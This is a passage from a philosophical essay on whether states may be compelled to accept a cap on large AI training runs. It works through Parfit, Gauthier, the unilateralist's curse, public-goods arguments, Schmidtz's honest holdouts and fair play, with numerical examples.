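Hobbes does condemn one sort of outsider, the man who insists on keeping things that he does not need and that others cannot do without. Hobbes compares him to a misshapen stone that builders throw away, and blames him for the war that follows. An honest holdout would deny that this description fits, because it thinks large training runs do a great deal of good and take nothing from anyone.

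### Parfit on theories that fail collectively

Hobbes's conclusion depends on a bleak picture of life without government. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit defined the fault in general terms, without relying on such a picture. A theory about how to act is directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if all the members of a group successfully follow it, the aims it gives each of them will be achieved less well than if none of them had followed it. Since everyone follows the theory successfully, the worse result is not due to miscalculation or weakness of will.

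A theory can defeat itself when everyone follows it only if it gives different people different aims. One example is the self-interest theory, under which each person should do whatever is best for himself. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties who both follow this theory perfectly end up worse off than if neither had followed it.

Parfit doubts that many two-party cases are real dilemmas. In the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, he points out, each side's choice might affect what the other did later. If so, it is no longer certain that arming is better for the side that arms. He thinks secret research may be a true dilemma, but doubts that building and deploying weapons is one, because each side can see what the other is doing. By the same reasoning, two states are more likely to face a true dilemma if they can hide their training runs from each other than if they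 can observe each other's.

Parfit argues that the self-interest theory does not refute itself, even though people who cooperate could say to people who do not, "We are better off than you, even by your own standard." Each cooperator does worse for himself than he could have done, given what the others did. Cooperators do better together, but the theory is about what each individual has reason to do, not what people should do together, and its answer is correct by its own standard. If self-interested people had to choose a code to teach in schools, they would choose some form of morality over the self-interest theory, but that is a different question.

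A government that cares only about its own interest and is in a true prisoner's dilemma makes no error of reasoning when it races to develop AI. People who call the race irrational usually mean that its result is bad for everyone, which can be true even if each government is rational.

Parfit thinks ordinary morality is in a weaker position. Most people believe they have special duties to their own children, friends, clients and fellow citizens. He asks us to imagine two parents who are strangers and cannot communicate. Each has four children, all in mortal danger, and can save either one of his own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live. If both save the other's, six live, three from each family. By doing what their morality requires, the parents together make things worse for both families.

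The defence that worked for self-interest is less convincing here. Parfit argues that most views treat morality as a collective code that answers the question "How should we all act?", and that an answer is defective if people frustrate the aims it gives them when they all follow it successfully. He adds that if the parents could talk, their own morality would tell each to promise to save the other's children on condition that the other promised the same, because that would be the best thing each could do for his own children.

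Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, strongly disagrees with Parfit's case for a more impersonal morality, including the claim that common-sense morality fails in its own terms. That claim depends on what morality is for. Someone who thinks morality is meant to guide each person separately could reply, like the self-interest theorist, that it was never meant to ensure collective success. But they would then have to accept that the two parents have nothing to regret in their moral code, only in their luck, when four more children could have lived.

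### Governments and their citizens

Parfit observes that most governments believe they should give priority to their own citizens. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma at a 1% danger measure benefits to each state's population. A government that puts its citizens first will then race whatever its rival does, because racing makes them better off. If both governments do this, each population gets 3.1 instead of the 6 it would have had from mutual restraint, even if the officials involved are not selfish, ambitious or short-sighted.

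Parfit's revision of common-sense morality has an ideal part and a practical part. Ideally, when common-sense duties are self-defeating, everyone should do what would better achieve the aims of each, so both governments should show restraint. In practice, some parties will not. Parfit therefore looks for the smallest number of participants, k, at which the people each participant is supposed to protect do better than if nobody had taken part. A party should give up its special priority for those people if it believes that at least k parties will do so.

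Suppose there are ten states, and restraint by any one of them takes 3 units from its own citizens and makes all ten populations safer by 1 unit each. If m states show restraint, their citizens get m − 3 and the citizens of the other states get m. Here k is 4, because four restraining states leave their own citizens 1 unit better off than if all ten had raced. The citizens of the six free riders get 4. If all ten states show restraint, everyone gets 7. On Parfit's view, four willing governments should go ahead even though each could do better for its citizens by dropping out.

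This assumes that each additional state's restraint adds a little safety. If one racer is enough to cause the disaster, then nine states that restrain themselves give up the benefits of racing and remain exposed to the danger. In that case k is 10, and while one state refuses, the revised morality does not require restraint of the other nine. Parfit's revision therefore requires the least of other states in the cases where a single holdout does the most damage.

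Parfit allows an exception for motives. Parents who could coolly leave their child to die to save three strangers might not love their children at all, so it may be better if they remain unable to do it. He doesn't think governments have this excuse, and he thinks they should be able to stop giving priority to their own citizens when that would be better for all their citizens.

Parfit also applies his argument only where every member of the group would gain, and declines to extend it to cases where most would gain and some would lose. His example is a rich man with bodyguards, who could accept a world where nobody helps strangers. A state that expects to win the race, or one that a cap would keep in second place, may resemble the rich man. If the danger is real, the citizens of a state that sincerely doubts it would also gain from restraint, and ideally that state should restrain itself.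 But Parfit's practical rules depend on what each party believes about the others, and if they are extended in the natural way to beliefs about the danger, a state that holds out sincerely has not broken them.

### From self-defeat to command

If a government agrees that its way of reasoning is bad for every population when every government shares it, it has a reason to want something to change. That alone does not entitle anyone to order the government to change, because many different changes would solve the problem.

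Parfit divides the solutions into two families. Political solutions alter the situation, either by making the harmful choice impossible or by attaching rewards and penalties. For AI, this might mean chips that cannot run very large computations, or fines for exceeding the cap. Psychological solutions alter the people. The most important of these are moral, and he lists four motives that would do the job:

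- trustworthiness, which lets each party promise to restrain if all the others promise too;
- reluctance to be a free rider;
- the Kantian motive of doing only what one could rationally will everyone to do;
- enough altruism to count the losses of others.

None of these motives requires a ruler. Parfit often prefers moral solutions because nobody has to enforce them. A joint promise is hard to arrange among millions of people, since one refusal stops it from taking effect, but it is much easier among the two or three states that lead in AI.

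He also sees the case for the political ones. Situations are often easier to change than people, and he says that it may be hard to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without a world government. This is a judgement about what would work, and it supports premise 3, that nothing less coercive would be enough. Someone who accepts it still has to show that a particular body is entitled to use coercion.

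One of Parfit's harsher examples shows the gap between finding that reasoning is self-defeating and justifying compulsion. In an overcrowded country, each couple may gain by having more children, although all lose if all do. Parfit considers compulsory sterilisation after the second child, reversible if a child died, and suggests that unanimous support in a referendum might remove what is horrendous in the compulsion. The couples' reasoning is equally self-defeating with or without the referendum, so the justification comes from the unanimous vote and would not extend to a couple who voted no.

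Hobbes bases the right to command on the agreement of those who submit. Another possible basis is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of when someone else's directive may replace one's own judgement. On both accounts, the right to command requires more than the fact that people's reasoning defeats itself when everyone follows it.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier, a Canadian-born philosopher, argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interest alone can give people reason to cooperate, without a ruler or a change of heart. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for itself at each choice. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating them, and pursues its own interest with everyone else. Since people can partly see each other's dispositions, a constrained maximiser can join beneficial arrangements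 that exclude known cheats. MacIntosh sets out the argument's main steps in *Two Gauthiers?*: having the disposition best serves a person's interests, so it is rational to acquire it, and once someone has acquired it, it is rational to act on it.

The benefit of constrained maximisation depends on how well the parties recognise each other. Consider a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which half of the states are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward ones. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into cooperating with probability q. In every other case both race. A constrained maximiser can then expect 1 + p − q/2, and a straightforward one 1 + 2q, so constraint is the better disposition only if p is more than two and a half times q. If p is 80% and q is 20%, a constrained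 maximiser can expect 1.7 and a straightforward one 1.4. If q rises to 40%, the figures are 1.6 and 1.8.

On this account, inspectors would be more useful than police, because inspection raises p and lowers q. But a state may find it harder than a person to have a reliable disposition. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before his successor revoked it, and a rival could reasonably wonder whether such an order showed the disposition of the state or only that of the current president.

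McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that the case for a cooperative disposition is logically independent of Gauthier's view about which terms are fair. China could accept that constrained maximisation is rational and still reject a cap that preserved an American lead.

The main objection is to the last step, from the rationality of the disposition to the rationality of the act. Parfit had attacked an inference of this form two years before Gauthier's book appeared. He imagines being enslaved on a desert island by a person who always carries out threats and has a bomb that could kill them both. Parfit's best escape is to become someone who visibly ignores all threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. He makes the change, but the other person forgets about it and threatens to explode the bomb unless Parfit fetches a coconut. Parfit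 ignores the threat, and they both die. He concludes that it was irrational to ignore that threat, even though it had been rational to become someone who would.

Gauthier argued that it can be rational to carry out a threat of nuclear retaliation after deterrence has failed, if it was rational to form the intention. Few people find that easy to believe. If Parfit is right, a government that finds it could safely cheat on an AI agreement has a self-interested reason to do so, even if it was sensible to become one that keeps its word.

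Hobbes's fool raises a version of this problem when he asks why he should keep an agreement if breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes replies that a known cheat is safe only if other people make mistakes, which he cannot count on. But the fool's best example is a breach that wins a kingdom and puts him beyond the power of everyone he betrayed. Hobbes answers that rebels cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that success would teach others to rebel in turn. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, it would be a similar prize, and a state that reasonably expected to win it would have less to fear from losing its reputation. Repeated dealings and good detection may not deter such a state from trying. A heavy enough penalty might, but the objection to Gauthier gives no reason to think anyone is entitled to impose it.

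### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every party had all four of Parfit's moral motives, the honest holdout, which differs from the others only in its estimate of the danger, would still exceed the cap. It is trustworthy, but it made no promise. It is not free riding, because it does not want what the others are providing. It passes the Kantian test, because it would be content for everyone to do the same. Its altruism gives it a reason to go ahead, since it believes that large training runs help people.

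Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who care only about the common good but differ in their estimates of a step's value. Any of them can take the step alone, and it would affect everyone. Each estimate contains some error, and each agent acts if its own estimate is positive, so the agent with the highest estimate effectively decides for the group. If the step is in fact harmful, adding agents makes it more likely that one will overestimate its value enough to take it.

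If each of N agents has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful release safe, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it rises to 65%, even though each developer is as careful as before and their judgements need not be biased.

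The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since, as Armstrong notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Four governments are thought to have kept its mechanism secret until the staff of an American magazine worked it out and published it in the late 1970s, because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm. Another example imagines a future in which any of twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphates. Nineteen decide against it, but the other goes ahead and lowers the temperature for everyone.

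The unilateralist's failure differs from the kind Parfit describes. He proves that a theory which gives everyone the same aims cannot be directly collectively self-defeating, but his proof covers only people who follow their theory successfully. The unilateralist shares everyone's aims but fails to achieve them because it makes a mistake.

### The principle of conformity and its limits

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the curse would be expected to cancel out if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to comply.

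Agents can share their evidence and arguments, which may remove the disagreement. They can also correct their estimates by asking what the step is probably worth, given that everyone else has judged it not worth taking. In one of the paper's examples, the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An agent in a pair should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and one in a group of four only if its estimate is above 1. Finally, agents can "comply in action, defy in thought" by keeping their own opinions but leaving the decision to the group, for instance by majority vote.

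Voting works well when the assumptions hold. Suppose each of the five developers also has a 10% chance of judging a good release harmful.

| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The bottom row shows the curse in reverse, which arises when any single party can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues' examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the vetoes of the Security Council's permanent members. Hobbes wrote that an assembly in which each member can cancel the votes of all the rest is often "a mute person" when the matter is most serious. If a good cap needed the consent of ten states, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be bad, it would fail 65% of the time. When a rule is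 worth having only if all states accept it, requiring state consent lets any one of them block it.

By this principle, an honest holdout that finds itself almost alone should therefore suspect that it is the one in error. This argument does not appeal to the holdout's interests, its fellow citizens or its sense of fairness, and it is a better argument against the holdout than anything in Hobbes, Parfit or Gauthier. However, it does not favour caution as such. If most states thought a cap was a mistake, the same principle would imply that the frightened minority should not block the larger training runs.

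It also assumes that the agents share values and report their estimates honestly, and both assumptions fit AI poorly. The United States and China each want to win, so a state may reject a cap because the cap would put it at a disadvantage. That is not a mistake that a vote could correct, and the state may present its self-interest as an honest estimate.

The calculation also assumes that the developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same research and often run similar safety tests, so they may all miss the same danger. Such shared errors reduce the advantage of majority voting over unilateral choice. If the five reached one common verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to about 25% under unilateral choice and rise from 0.9% to about 5% under majority voting. A dissenter may also know something that the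 others do not, in which case outvoting it would discard the group's best evidence.

Another objection is that many advances came from people who defied nearly everyone around them, and one online essay is titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. They also consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most people with access to them, and suggest that a wider electorate might have approved.

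A vote among only the developers able to release a system would leave out billions of people whom the release might affect. It would also leave out anyone who had considered building such a system and stopped because they thought it too dangerous, so the voters would lean towards release. National law does not solve the problem either, because the state with the most favourable view of the technology will permit what the others forbid, and the unilateralist's curse will reappear among states.

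Groups have sometimes dealt with this by agreement. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended research that recombined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced broadly accepted guidelines. Those scientists chose to defer, but Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a case where one party would not. Five nations are able to alter the climate, and four will accept the result of a vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be fair to deny the fifth nation a vote, but that would not stop it from going ahead.

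## AI safety as a public good, and the case for compulsion

Compulsion might stop the fifth nation. The best-known argument for it concerns public goods, which are benefits that everyone wants and that nobody can withhold from people who refuse to pay. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an early version in *Of the origin of government*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours who own a meadow in common can agree to drain it, because each can easily find out what the other intends and sees that the project will collapse if he does not do his part. A thousand owners could not manage it, because they would have trouble agreeing on a plan and more trouble carrying it out, with each looking for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

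Suppose draining the meadow is worth 100 to each owner and an equal share of the work costs each of them 75. If there are two owners and one backs out, the project ends and he gets 0 instead of 25. If there are a thousand owners and one backs out, everyone else's share rises by less than 0.1, so they still drain the meadow and he gets 100 instead of 25.

Hume's remedy is for government to make all thousand owners contribute to draining the meadow. Magistrates can do this because they have an interest in their subjects' prosperity and need nobody's agreement to a plan. In this way, he writes, government often forces people "to seek their own advantage". He takes for granted that the owners want the meadow drained. He also assumes that magistrates have no stake in most of the disputes they settle, but disinterested parties are hard to find among states. The governments that would run an international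 body for AI would have a stake in its decisions, because its rules would bind them too.

### The argument premise by premise

A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can keep others from enjoying. Economists call these properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses them to sort goods into four kinds.

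| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **The provider can exclude people** | private good (food, clothes) | club good (a film in a cinema) |
| **The provider cannot exclude people** | common resource (fish stocks) | public good (national defence) |

A good can move from one kind to another. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology allowed broadcasters to shut out people who had not paid. "Good" is also a technical term here and does not imply that anyone benefits. Anomaly (2015), in *Public goods and government action*, gives the example of a museum in Tel Aviv that glorifies Nazism and charges no admission, which would be a public good even though hardly anyone would want it.

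Applied to AI, the public goods argument for compulsion has five premises.

1. Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good.
2. Every state values this safety at more than its share of the cost.
3. A state that pays nothing is as safe as one that pays, so each has reason to leave the cost to others, and states left to themselves will provide too little.
4. Compulsion would provide enough, and nothing milder would.
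5. A body may force parties to contribute to something that each of them wants and cannot otherwise get.

It follows that an international body may force every state to contribute.

Few writers spell out the public-goods argument for compulsion. Baltzly (2020), in *concerning publicized goods*, finds that it usually appears as the slogan that markets will not supply public goods, so governments must. This rests on the assumptions that government is the only remedy and that more public goods are always desirable. By that reasoning, a state could justify taxing its citizens to make the whole atmosphere smell of lilac. The usual fix is a cost-benefit test, which limits governments to public goods whose total benefits exceed their total costs.

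This repair weakens the argument elsewhere. The second premise is that every state gains, but a cap can pass a cost-benefit test even if some states lose, as long as total gains exceed total losses. The fifth premise would not apply to a state that the cap left worse off.

Anomaly quotes A. C. Pigou, one of the economists who developed the theory, who warned in 1932 that public authorities are liable to ignorance, pressure from particular interests and corruption, so showing that a market is imperfect does not show that a government would do better. His warning seems to apply well to an international body for AI, which would have to rely on a handful of companies for much of its technical knowledge.

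### What "AI safety" covers

The first premise is about safety from catastrophe, but people also use "AI safety" to mean several other things, some of which are not public goods.

| What "AI safety" may mean | Does use leave less for others? | Can the provider exclude people? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No | public |
| A catastrophe avoided | No | No | public |
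| Common standards | No | Not from the text, but from certification | public, with a club attached |
| Secure model weights | No | Yes, while the security holds | club |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | private |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Copying them does not use them up, so a company that keeps them secret owns a club good. If it publishes them, they become a public good in the economist's sense, however dangerous the model is. Securing the weights protects the company's investment and also protects everyone else from what thieves might do with the model. Since the company pays for security mainly to protect itself, it will probably buy less than the rest of the world would like.

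Computing power is a private good, because a chip that is training one model cannot train another at the same time, and its owner can keep others from using it. But Baltzly points out that almost any private good becomes a public one if a government guarantees universal access to it, and he calls the results publicized goods. If the UN guaranteed every country enough computing power to train its own models, that guarantee would be a public good, and someone could then use the public goods argument to justify making rich states pay for it. Calling the guarantee a public good does not justify such a scheme, though other reasons might.

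Private goods can also help pay for public ones. Eighteenth-century lighthouses shone for every passing ship, but British ports could turn ships away, so the authorities often collected lighthouse fees there. Access to chips and markets could be used in the same way, if suppliers sold only to states that kept to the cap. This would be pressure in the sense used earlier, and it would not require claiming that the buyer has a duty to obey. It would work badly against a state with its own chips and a large domestic market, such as the United States and, increasingly, China.

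### Scientists and policy researchers on safety as a public good

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and issued a statement on the dangers of advanced AI. Gardels reproduces its recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists held that because the risks are global, states must "recognize AI safety as a global public good" and work towards global governance.

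The statement calls for an international body to ensure that states register advanced models, disclose information about them and set tripwires. The body could eventually enforce its standards with penalties, such as loss of access to markets. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying themselves without human control or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. States, companies and philanthropists would also pay into funds for independent safety research, with the funds growing to a third of global spending on AI research and development.

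The research funds and the red lines supply different goods. Published research needs money, and it matters little who provides it, whereas avoiding a catastrophe requires restraint from every developer able to cause one. The statement classes both as a global public good, but that alone does not establish whom the new body should bind or what it should require of them.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues are more cautious about the idea in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led paper from March 2025. They accept that companies will tend to take too few precautions, because each company bears the cost of its own while the whole world shares the benefit. They think the public goods framework gives governments a reason to spend money on safety and to coordinate. They recommend no particular policy, and much of the paper is about what could go wrong.

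One worry is that if safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may escape theirs. Another is what Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox. Work that makes a model more reliable or easier to understand often makes it more useful too, so a state that shares its safety research may be helping a rival. Plans for responding to incidents and mechanisms for shutting systems down are easier to share because they add little to what a model can do. Companies that must give away their advances may also have less reason to fund them. Poorer countries may think safety requirements would slow their development, as many of them thought emissions limits would in the climate negotiations.

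These doubts count against the idea that everyone should contribute the same thing, but they don't refute the first premise, at least when the good is an avoided catastrophe. Forcing a state to publish its safety research could make a race more dangerous if the research also improved its rivals' models. A uniform rule could also put the heaviest burden on countries that have done nothing to create the danger.

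### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Public goods also differ in how individual contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules in 1983, and Scott Barrett later applied them to relations between states in his book *Why Cooperate?* Under the first rule, contributions add up, as cuts in carbon emissions do. For a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution counts. Hirshleifer's example was an island whose inhabitants each build a dike along their own stretch of coast, so the lowest dike determines whether everyone floods. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when one country deflects an asteroid and saves all the others.

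Suppose that four states make an effort of 8 and a fifth makes an effort of 1.

| How efforts combine | Level of the good | Level if the fifth state also makes an effort of 8 | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 33 | 40 | enough of the large contributors |
| Weakest link | 1 | 8 | everyone |
| Best shot | 8 | 8 | one able and willing state |

The case for binding the fifth state is weak if efforts add up and weaker still if only the best one counts. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system will behave, would be a best-shot good. A state that expected to gain more from the breakthrough than it cost could fund the work alone. Whether the others would then owe it a share of the cost is a question of fairness, but the world would have the breakthrough either way. But a safety technique protects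 people only if developers use it. If it makes models slower or more expensive to run, some developers will be tempted to leave it out, and getting them all to use it becomes a weakest-link problem.

Blomquist and colleagues class shared safety standards as a good that needs contributions from many states, and warn that developers might otherwise move to places with lighter rules. If enough developers moved, a single permissive state could undo much of what the others had achieved, and standards would start to resemble a weakest-link good.

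Barrett's example of a weakest-link good is the eradication of smallpox. While the virus was still spreading in one country, as it was in Somalia until 1977, no other country was safe from its return. Preventing an AI catastrophe that any one developer could cause has nearly the same structure. If nine careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless tenth has a 5% chance, the total risk is about 5.9%, assuming the chances are independent. If the nine careful developers halve their risk, the total falls only to about 5.4%. If the careless one instead reduces its risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 1%.

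A body trying to prevent such a catastrophe would therefore have to bind nearly every capable developer, and how many there are depends partly on how quickly others catch up with the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Raschka put the best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. If a cap bound only the companies with the best closed models, other developers might pass it within a few months.

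That inference is uncertain, because benchmark scores are a rough measure of danger and developers who follow may slow down when they have no leader to learn from. Also, most people who can download and run Kimi could not carry out a training run anywhere near the cap, so the cap would have to bind perhaps a few dozen organisations in a few countries. Preventing misuse of existing models could involve many more people, because once the weights are public the weakest link may be any user with enough hardware.

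The weakest-link structure also affects who is likely to refuse. On Hirshleifer's island, an owner who neglects his dike floods his own land along with everyone else's, so he cannot free ride, just as neither of Hume's two neighbours could. If he still refuses when all the others have built their dikes, either he cannot afford to build one or he does not think it is worth the cost.

With AI, a state may still be tempted to exceed the cap, because doing so adds only a risk of catastrophe. It may accept a small risk to everybody for a large gain to itself while hoping that other states hold back. In the worked example of two racing states, this temptation disappeared once the danger from a single racer passed 4%. As the danger grows, then, fewer of the states that understand it should free ride, and a larger share of the states that refuse the cap will be ones that do not believe in the danger.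 Compulsion would then fall mostly on states that sincerely doubt the danger, and the public goods argument applies least to them.

### Schmidtz on honest holdouts

In *The Limits of Government* (1991), the philosopher David Schmidtz centred his objection to the public goods argument on such people. He thinks the argument is attractive because its moral assumptions are modest, since the state appears only to help people get what they already want. But if everyone really wants the good at the price, they could sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. Nobody would then gain by refusing, since he would have to go without the good.

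A person who refuses even on these terms may be an honest holdout. Compulsion prevents free riding, but it also makes this person pay for something he does not want. Garrett, in *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of the book, sets out what Schmidtz thinks follows:

- If the group knows that it contains no honest holdouts, it does not need coercion, because it can require everyone's signature.
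- If it contains some and can tell who they are, it still does not need coercion, because it can leave them out and require the signatures of the rest.
- If it contains some and cannot tell who they are, it may need coercion, but it must then justify using some people as means to the ends of others.

Schmidtz adds that coercion may be the most efficient way for the others to get what they want, but that saying so "does not even begin to discharge the burden of proof". In his earlier dissertation, *Public goods and the justification of political authority* (1988), he argues that real public goods problems are messier than the models, which means coercion may be necessary after all but is also harder to justify.

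Suppose that ten states are considering a cap on AI development that would make each of them lose 3 units of benefit from AI. Nine of them value the extra safety at 7, so each would gain 4 overall. The tenth has studied the evidence and concluded that the cap would make nobody safer, so it values the cap at 0 and would lose 3. The cap passes a cost-benefit test, since the total benefit is 63 and the total loss is 30. But by its own estimate, the tenth state would be right to object that the other nine are making it give up benefits for their project.

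One response is that the tenth state is mistaken about its own interests. Anomaly argues that governments should consider what people would want if their preferences were reasonably well informed. In the early 2000s many British and American parents refused a measles vaccine because they believed it caused autism, and he does not think their demand to end vaccination requirements should have counted for much. But nobody had replicated the study behind that scare, and the journal that published it eventually retracted it. No comparable evidence settles how dangerous a large training run is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that whoever works out what others would want if better informed may substitute their own preferences.

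AI fits badly into Schmidtz's list of cases. One of his examples is AIDS research, which willing donors could fund without the unwilling. The nine states cannot secure safety this way if the tenth has a developer capable of causing the catastrophe. Leaving the tenth out would defeat the purpose of the cap, even if the nine were certain that its refusal was sincere. Schmidtz allows that coercion may be necessary when a group cannot identify its honest holdouts, but with a weakest-link good it may be necessary even when the group can. His objection is then harder to answer, because the nine cannot justify coercing the tenth by saying that they took it for a free rider.

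### Whether anyone can tell a holdout from a free rider

Defenders of compulsion often reply that sincere and insincere refusals look the same. Anomaly thinks they are often difficult, and sometimes impossible, to tell apart when the good is global. Garrett describes how the problem could arise even under Schmidtz's own contract. If the organiser responds to a failed first attempt by leaving out everyone who refused, a free rider does best to refuse at first and wait for the second attempt. The organiser could prevent this by committing to a single offer, and Garrett thinks the disadvantages of delay or pressure from neighbours might also lead a free rider to sign the first time. Klosko (1992), who also reviewed the book, doubts that a contract requiring everyone to contribute would work in a large society, where often nobody would notice if one person didn't.

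This is a good practical argument for a rule without exemptions, but it does not fully answer Schmidtz. It explains why the group may need to coerce honest holdouts, but not what entitles the group to do so. A city may fine every passenger without a ticket because it cannot tell who lost one from who never bought one. Most people accept this because the fine is small and the passengers chose to board. A cap could place a heavy burden on a state, and a state that never joined the agreement has made no similar choice.

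States' motives are also easier to judge than citizens'. Only a few states matter, and outsiders have some chance of detecting a very large training run. How a state treats its rivals is also evidence of its motives. A free rider wants the others to hold back, whereas an honest holdout has no safety reason to care whether they do. A government that calls the danger imaginary at home but demands restraint abroad gives others reason to doubt its sincerity. This evidence is imperfect, because a state may want its rival to slow down simply to win.

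Economists have also designed schemes that reward honesty. In the Groves–Clarke mechanism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each party states what it would gain or lose from a good. If the stated amounts add up to zero or more, the group provides the good, and each party receives the sum of the others' amounts, or pays it if that sum is negative. Suppose a cap would bring state A a gain of 25 and state B a loss of 24. If both report honestly, the cap goes ahead, B receives 25, A pays 24, and each ends up 1 ahead. B cannot profit by exaggerating its loss, because A's figure sets the amount B receives, and if B claimed a loss of more than 25, there would be no cap and no payment.

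These payments would be expensive. If the cap were worth 25 to each of the two states, each would receive 25, and someone would have to provide the total of 50. A national government might raise the money through taxes, but there is no world treasury that could do so.

### Paying the holdout

If the tenth state loses 3 from the cap and the other nine gain 4 each, the nine can compensate it. If each gives it 0.5, the tenth state receives 4.5 and ends up 1.5 ahead, while each of the nine still gains 3.5. Economists often use a weaker condition, the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. A cap that passes this test could still leave the tenth state worse off, so the test does not answer that state's objection. Many governments defended free trade agreements by pointing to gains large enough to compensate the workers who lost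 from them, but many of those workers received nothing.

Actual compensation answers Schmidtz's objection but, like the concessions in the two-state race, it makes compulsion unnecessary if the tenth state accepts it. If that state refuses the money, the nine can impose the cap and pay anyway, as a government takes land for a railway and pays the owner. But the owner can ask a court to decide what the land is worth. Someone would have to set the tenth state's compensation against its will, and the authority to do that is part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

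Payment also gives states a reason to hold out. Klosko observes that when a contract requires everyone to sign, each party has enormous leverage. With a weakest-link good, every capable state is in that position. The nine states could pay up to 36 together and be no worse off, so the tenth might demand 30 when 3 would cover its loss. A second state might then claim to doubt the danger too, so that it would also be paid. A state that expects to win the race could ask for more than the others are able to pay without exaggerating its loss.

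### Harm instead of an unpaid benefit

Defenders of compulsion can also compare the tenth state to a drunk driver, whom the police may stop whether or not this benefits him. Anomaly draws on Gerald Dworkin's account of paternalism, which holds that a law is paternalistic only if it overrides people's judgement about conduct that affects only themselves. On this account, a law requiring smallpox vaccination is not paternalistic if its purpose is to stop people from infecting others.

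This reply is much better than the other two. If large training runs are dangerous, a state that permits them is creating the danger the others want to avoid, not merely declining to contribute to safety, as the public goods argument assumes. It then makes no difference whether the tenth state values the cap at 7 or at 0. Exempting that state would not be neutral either, because nobody can opt out of a public good or its absence, and the other nine would have to live with the level of danger it chose.

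Schmidtz himself seems to accept an argument of this kind. According to Klosko, Schmidtz holds that a person without a government has a right to punish those who wrong her, but no right to put bystanders at unnecessary risk by doing so. If a state can punish with less risk to bystanders, her right lapses, even though she never agreed to give it up. Klosko replies that Schmidtz does not explain how the state acquired the right to decide how risky her conduct is. People disagree about such things, and Klosko notes that John Locke required consent partly for that reason. An honest holdout disagrees with the other states mainly about the size of the risk, so before they could bind it on the ground of harm, they would have to explain what gives them the right to judge that risk.

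The appeal to harm also justifies less than the public goods argument did. It could justify stopping a dangerous training run, but not making every state pay into the research funds that the Venice scientists proposed, because a country with no advanced developers endangers nobody by withholding its money. If such a country owes a contribution, it must be for another reason, such as the benefit it receives from what the others pay for.

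## Fairness: does benefiting from others' restraint create a duty?

Many people think anyone who gains from others' efforts owes them something in return. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape a death sentence partly because he would be free riding on his fellow Athenians, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*. If this idea is sound, a country with advanced AI developers could owe it to the states that restrain their own developers to do the same. A country without such developers could owe money for safety research that protects it.

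### The principle of fair play

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its modern form in 1955. He argued that when people limit their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit from theirs. The beneficiaries owe this duty to the other participants, even if officials enforce the rules. If nine states kept to the cap and a tenth benefited from their restraint, the tenth would owe restraint to the nine, not to the agency that ran the inspections.

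The American philosopher John Rawls stated the conditions more fully in 1964:

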